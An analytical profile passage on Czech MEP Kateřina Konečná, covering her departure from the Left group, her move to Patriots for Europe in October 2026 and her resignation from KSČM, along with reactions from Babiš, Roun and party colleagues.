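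Dolejš is harsher about Konečná personally. He says the 2022 congress told the leadership to unite with the broader left, and the leadership did the opposite. He blames her for adopting the idea of joining the left and right extremes, which he associates with the political scientist Petr Drulák, and for turning KSČM into a second-rate version of SPD, Tomio Okamura's anti-immigration party. However, he also writes that the party's reformist side had been dying for years and that the recent changes had earlier roots. Her own statements on Russia support that part of his account. Much of the party's outlook predated the alliance, though the alliance gave nationalism a bigger place in KSČM's politics.

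Under Konečná, Stačilo! won more votes in 2025 than KSČM had won alone in 2021, and it had doubled the number of seats in Brussels. But the Communists and Social Democrats (SOCDEM), running separately in 2021, had won about 444,000 votes between them, 8.25% of the total. Their joint list in 2025 won little more than half as many. Many of those voters may have left for ANO, which gained about 480,000 votes, although national totals cannot show how individuals moved. The alliance failed to unite the left, and it did not attract enough "patriotic" voters to make up for the loss.

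Stačilo! failed again in the 2026 Senate and local elections, according to Novinky.cz's *Konečná může do čela Stačilo!, chystá se i nový projekt* (2026). Konečná nevertheless said in November that she would spend the next two years trying to unite the left.

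## Why did she leave the Left group, join Patriots for Europe and quit her party?

Konečná quit the Left group in 2024 and KSČM in November 2026. A political group exists only inside the European Parliament, and its members keep their national parties, though some profiles confuse joining a group with joining a party. Joining the Patriots did not make her a member of ANO or end her membership of KSČM.

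| Period | Political group | National party |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 – July 2024 | The Left (earlier GUE/NGL) | KSČM |
| July 2024 – 20 October 2026 | Non-attached | KSČM |
| 21 October – early November 2026 | Patriots for Europe | KSČM |
| Since early November 2026 | Patriots for Europe | None |

Neither decision put her seat at risk, because MEPs hold their mandates personally. She can stay until the 2029 election even without the support of Stačilo! or KSČM.

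### The break with the Left in 2024

Stačilo! won two seats in June 2024, and its MEPs, Konečná and Ondřej Dostál, started the new term without a group. Májíček writes that the Left refused to take them because of Dostál's views, which Májíček calls openly racist. His column is hostile to both politicians, and no second source confirms the refusal or the reason. There is no known public statement from the Left or reply from Dostál.

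Májíček's account is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Konečná didn't ask to stay in the group without Dostál. She could presumably have done so, since she had been a member for ten years and had served as its treasurer. She may have felt bound to Dostál because they had campaigned together, or wanted a different group altogether.

In October 2026, Konečná said that after the 2024 election there had been hope of a first "conservative left" group in the European Parliament, as Radio Prague International's *Parlement européen* (2026) reported. The label usually means parties that want a strong welfare state and public ownership but oppose immigration and much of climate policy. The likeliest partners were Sahra Wagenknecht's alliance in Germany, with six MEPs, and Slovak prime minister Robert Fico's party, Smer, with five. Together with Stačilo!, they had 13 MEPs from three countries, too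 few to form a group. Almost halfway through the term, Konečná concluded that the group would not form.

Both accounts could be true, since the Left may have refused Dostál when Konečná was already hoping for something new. But they differ on who was responsible, and without the Left's version it is impossible to say whether the refusal or her hope for something new came first.

Konečná's statement also criticised the Left's policies, though this explains why she did not return to the group in 2026. Zachová's *Kateřina Konečná se přidává k Babišovým Patriotům* (2026) reports that she had considered going back but thought the group's politics and internal relations had changed since the election. Domácí Politika's *Bývalá šéfka KSČM Konečná vstoupila do frakce Patriotů, kde sedí ANO* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Left now supports "boundless migration or the Green Deal in its most drastic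 form".

That is a campaigner's description, and the group seems to have changed less than it suggests. The Left defended the right to asylum and called for stronger climate policy throughout Konečná's membership, while Stačilo! campaigned against the Green Deal in 2024. Her positions had probably shifted more than the group's.

### Two years without a group

Konečná was non-attached for two years and three months, which Domácí Politika rounds up to two and a half years. She kept her committee places, and in April 2026 she was still a full member of IMCO and had three substitute seats. Parliament's profile page from that month also lists her on the delegation for relations with China and in two joint assemblies, one with African, Caribbean and Pacific parliamentarians and one with African parliamentarians only. By June she had swapped her substitute seat on agriculture for one on international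 trade.

She could also still speak in plenary sessions. In March 2026 she took part in debates on a package of energy measures and on online child sexual abuse.

Not having a group affected her legislative work. On 8 June 2026, MP of the Week, a website that republishes Parliament's records of MEPs' meetings, listed no shadow rapporteur posts for her since the 2024 election. She had no group to appoint her, so the lack of posts doesn't measure her effort, but she had lost the position from which she had worked on medicines, chargers and the AI Act.

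When she joined the Patriots, Konečná said she had put forward hundreds of proposals and amendments as a non-attached MEP, and that they failed only because no relevant group backed them. Parliament's rules make this credible. Any committee member can table amendments in committee, but in the full Parliament an amendment needs the backing of a committee, a political group or at least 36 MEPs, so a non-attached MEP has to collect signatures for what a group can do on its own. Still, both the number and the explanation are Konečná's. Many amendments fail even with a group's backing, and some of hers would have failed anyway because most MEPs disagreed with them.

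She continued to meet lobbyists and diplomats, declaring 20 meetings between July 2024 and June 2026, which ranked her 509th of 718 MEPs. The ranking is only a rough guide because it depends on what each MEP reports. Four of the meetings were with China's mission to the EU, more than with anyone else, which fits her seat on the China delegation. One of these, in June 2025, was about relations after China had lifted its sanctions on MEPs.

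Most of the other meetings concerned subjects she had worked on before. In the first months of the term she met the European Cancer Organisation, a doctors' association and a kidney health alliance. She also met carmakers and other industrial companies several times, and her last declared meeting was about the future of the steel industry. In early 2026 she had two meetings listed under the file on the EU's cardiovascular disease strategy, one with a Czech association of traditional shops and the other with European cigar manufacturers, who wanted to talk about tobacco regulation.

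### The move to the Patriots

According to Parliament's register, all of Konečná's committee seats ended on 20 October 2026, including her full seat on IMCO and her substitute seat on international trade. The register lists her as a member of Patriots for Europe from 21 October. She announced the move on X that morning and said the decision was not sudden.

Konečná presented the decision mainly as a way to carry out the Stačilo! programme. The conservative-left group had not formed and her proposals were failing, so she looked for the existing group closest to her. According to Zachová, she cited an internal analysis of votes and of the groups' political statements, which found that Stačilo! had most in common with the Patriots. She said that her priorities and commitments to voters had not changed, and that membership did not mean she would agree with or vote for everything the group proposed.

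The analysis is internal, so outsiders cannot check it. Its result is believable, since both Stačilo! and the Patriots oppose the Green Deal and want to limit the EU's powers. But voting together is a poor guide to shared aims, especially among MEPs who often vote against the majority. A Communist may reject a law because it does too little to restrain companies, while a nationalist may reject it because the EU proposed it. Konečná had already voted alongside MEPs from the right in May 2023, when she opposed the draft AI Act in committee.

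She also went further in her announcement than a practical arrangement required. She attached an extract from the declaration in which the group said the European Union had "turned against Europeans", and wrote that she had always been a patriot and would remain one.

With 85 MEPs, the Patriots are the third-largest group, behind the centre-right European People's Party and the Social Democrats. The largest party in the group is France's National Rally, and others include Hungary's Fidesz, Matteo Salvini's League from Italy, Austria's FPÖ and Spain's Vox. Konečná became the ninth of the 21 Czech MEPs to sit there. Of the other eight, seven are from ANO and one, Antonín Staněk, came from the joint list of two smaller parties, Přísaha and the Motorists.

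It is unclear how the group admitted her. Babiš told the Chamber of Deputies on 22 October that the Patriots had yet to vote on her entry, although Parliament's register already listed her as a member. There is no known report of the result. The Patriots may have approved her quickly, before or after Babiš spoke. In June 2026 the European Conservatives and Reformists admitted another Czech MEP, Nikola Bartůšek, a day earlier than the news site Politico had expected, according to Týden's *Europoslankyně Bartůšek se v EP připojila ke konzervativní frakci* (2026). By early November, Czech newspapers and Konečná's own party were treating her membership as settled.

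Her new committee seats are also unconfirmed. Nominations now go through the Patriots, who may or may not have returned her to IMCO.

### How much a larger group can offer

As a member of the Patriots, Konečná can again become a shadow rapporteur and share in the group's speaking time. How much influence this brings her depends on how the other groups treat the Patriots. When Parliament elected its vice-presidents in July 2024, the pro-European groups applied a "cordon sanitaire", an agreement to keep the far right out of important posts. Agence Europe's *Cordon sanitaire prevents Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations groups* names two defeated candidates from the Patriots, Klára Dostálová of ANO and the Frenchman Fabrice Leggeri. The Left has far fewer MEPs, but its candidate, Younous Omarjee, won a vice-presidency with 311 votes.

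The barrier has weakened since then. *Ova žena ruši 'sanitarni kordon'* (2026), a June article on the Croatian news site tportal, described the far right as moving from the margins of the European Parliament to the centre of its decisions. It named Marieke Ehlers, an MEP from Geert Wilders's Dutch Freedom Party, as one of the people behind the change. In July 2025 the Patriots had also obtained an important report, on the EU's 2040 climate target, for the ANO member Ondřej Knotek. His group opposed the target, but Parliament backed it that November. Konečná has a better chance of getting a report than she had as a non-attached MEP, but she would still need votes from groups that may not want to work with hers.

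### Reactions in Prague and Brussels

In the Chamber, Babiš defended Konečná's entry into the Patriots, though he said he disagreed with her on some international and domestic questions. He saw common ground between her and the group on sovereign states, the Green Deal and illegal migration. These matched the aims he had named when ANO helped to found the group in 2024, according to Radio Prague International's *Klára Dostálová from ANO elected vice-president of Patriots for Europe*.

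Babiš also argued that people should not equate Konečná the MEP with Konečná the Communist, according to Novinky's *Komunisty už nepotřebujeme, je tu ANO, vysvětloval Babiš přestup Konečné k Patriotům* (2026). This was hard to sustain, since she was still a member of KSČM and had led it until May. He added that nobody needed a communist party any more because ANO was a "catch-all" movement, a remark unlikely to have helped her with her colleagues.

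According to Májek, Babiš complained later in the debate that the Communists had "blackmailed" his earlier minority government over defence spending, and he named Konečná as the one who did it. He was describing political bargaining in late 2020, when KSČM demanded that 10 billion crowns be cut from the defence budget in return for its support. Konečná was then a vice-chair of the party, but she sat in the European Parliament and had no vote in the Chamber. She is not known to have replied to his accusation.

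Dostálová, whom the Patriots elected as one of their vice-presidents in 2024, is not known to have commented publicly on Konečná's arrival. The Brussels news site Rapporteur, formerly Euractiv, described Konečná as a Czech Communist who had joined the far right after ten years in the most left-wing group.

The decision surprised KSČM. Konečná had prepared it in secret, without discussing it with the leadership, according to Novinky's *Konečná je zrádce, zní z KSČM* (2026), and some of her colleagues called it treacherous. Milan Krajča, a vice-chair of the party, objected that the Patriots brought together right-wing, anti-communist politicians. Petra Prokšanová, another KSČM politician, also protested at once, according to Májíček. The Communist Youth Union spoke of betrayal and asked the leadership to discipline Konečná.

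Roman Roun, who had beaten Krajča in the leadership election in May, was milder and did not publicly demand that Konečná leave. He said he personally regarded the Patriots as a non-communist group and disagreed with her decision, and he called a meeting of the party's executive committee to discuss it.

The move surprised Dostál too. He initially remained non-attached, but according to Májíček, he then began to consider joining a group and was drawn to Europe of Sovereign Nations. That group includes Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Czech party SPD, and Májíček places it further to the right than the Patriots on some questions. Stačilo!'s two MEPs could therefore end up in rival far-right groups.

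### Leaving KSČM

The executive committee met on Tuesday, 3 November 2026. Konečná told its members that she would make their decision easier by resigning, and she made this public on Facebook the next day. Her wording suggests that the committee was considering action against her, as the youth union had asked, but there is no known vote to expel or punish her.

She said she was leaving to protect the party. She wrote that unsuccessful KSČM officials had started a "lynching" over her move to the Patriots, perhaps to cover up their own debacle in every election, and that she did not want the whole party to suffer for it. The charge is awkward coming from her, because she led both KSČM and the Stačilo! campaign in the 2025 parliamentary election, the worst of the recent defeats. She thanked the members who had supported her, called on the party to unite and praised Roun as a very talented politician.

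Roun described her departure as a service to KSČM. In a statement to the Czech news agency ČTK, which Hospodářské noviny published, he said that Konečná would keep defending the party's programme in the European Parliament, work closely with KSČM and join no other party. He added that she refused to let her membership benefit members who cared less about electoral success than about interests that were hard to explain rationally. He named nobody, but Krajča, his defeated rival, had been the sharpest critic in the leadership, and the quarrel over the Patriots had become part of an older contest for control of the party.

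The arrangement spared Roun a choice between disciplining his predecessor and defending a decision he disagreed with, and spared Konečná a longer dispute. KSČM, however, lost its last representative in a national or European parliament. It has no deputies, and Dostál was never a member, as Domácí Politika's *Konečná po 21 letech opouští KSČM kvůli přestupu k Patriotům* (2026) points out.

Roun's promise that Konečná will defend the programme is informal. KSČM can no longer discipline her, and her group may expect her to vote differently. The tension will be greatest on economic questions, where the Communists want higher taxes on companies and state control of key industries, while many of the Patriots' parties want neither. Konečná has reserved the right to vote against the group, but she has not said on which subjects she expects to do so.

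In her resignation statement, she also wrote that the left as a whole was again choosing division and refusing to cooperate after its failure in the 2025 election. She called this a huge mistake, arguing that opinions divide the left while the right is united by "troughs", a common Czech word for well-paid public posts.
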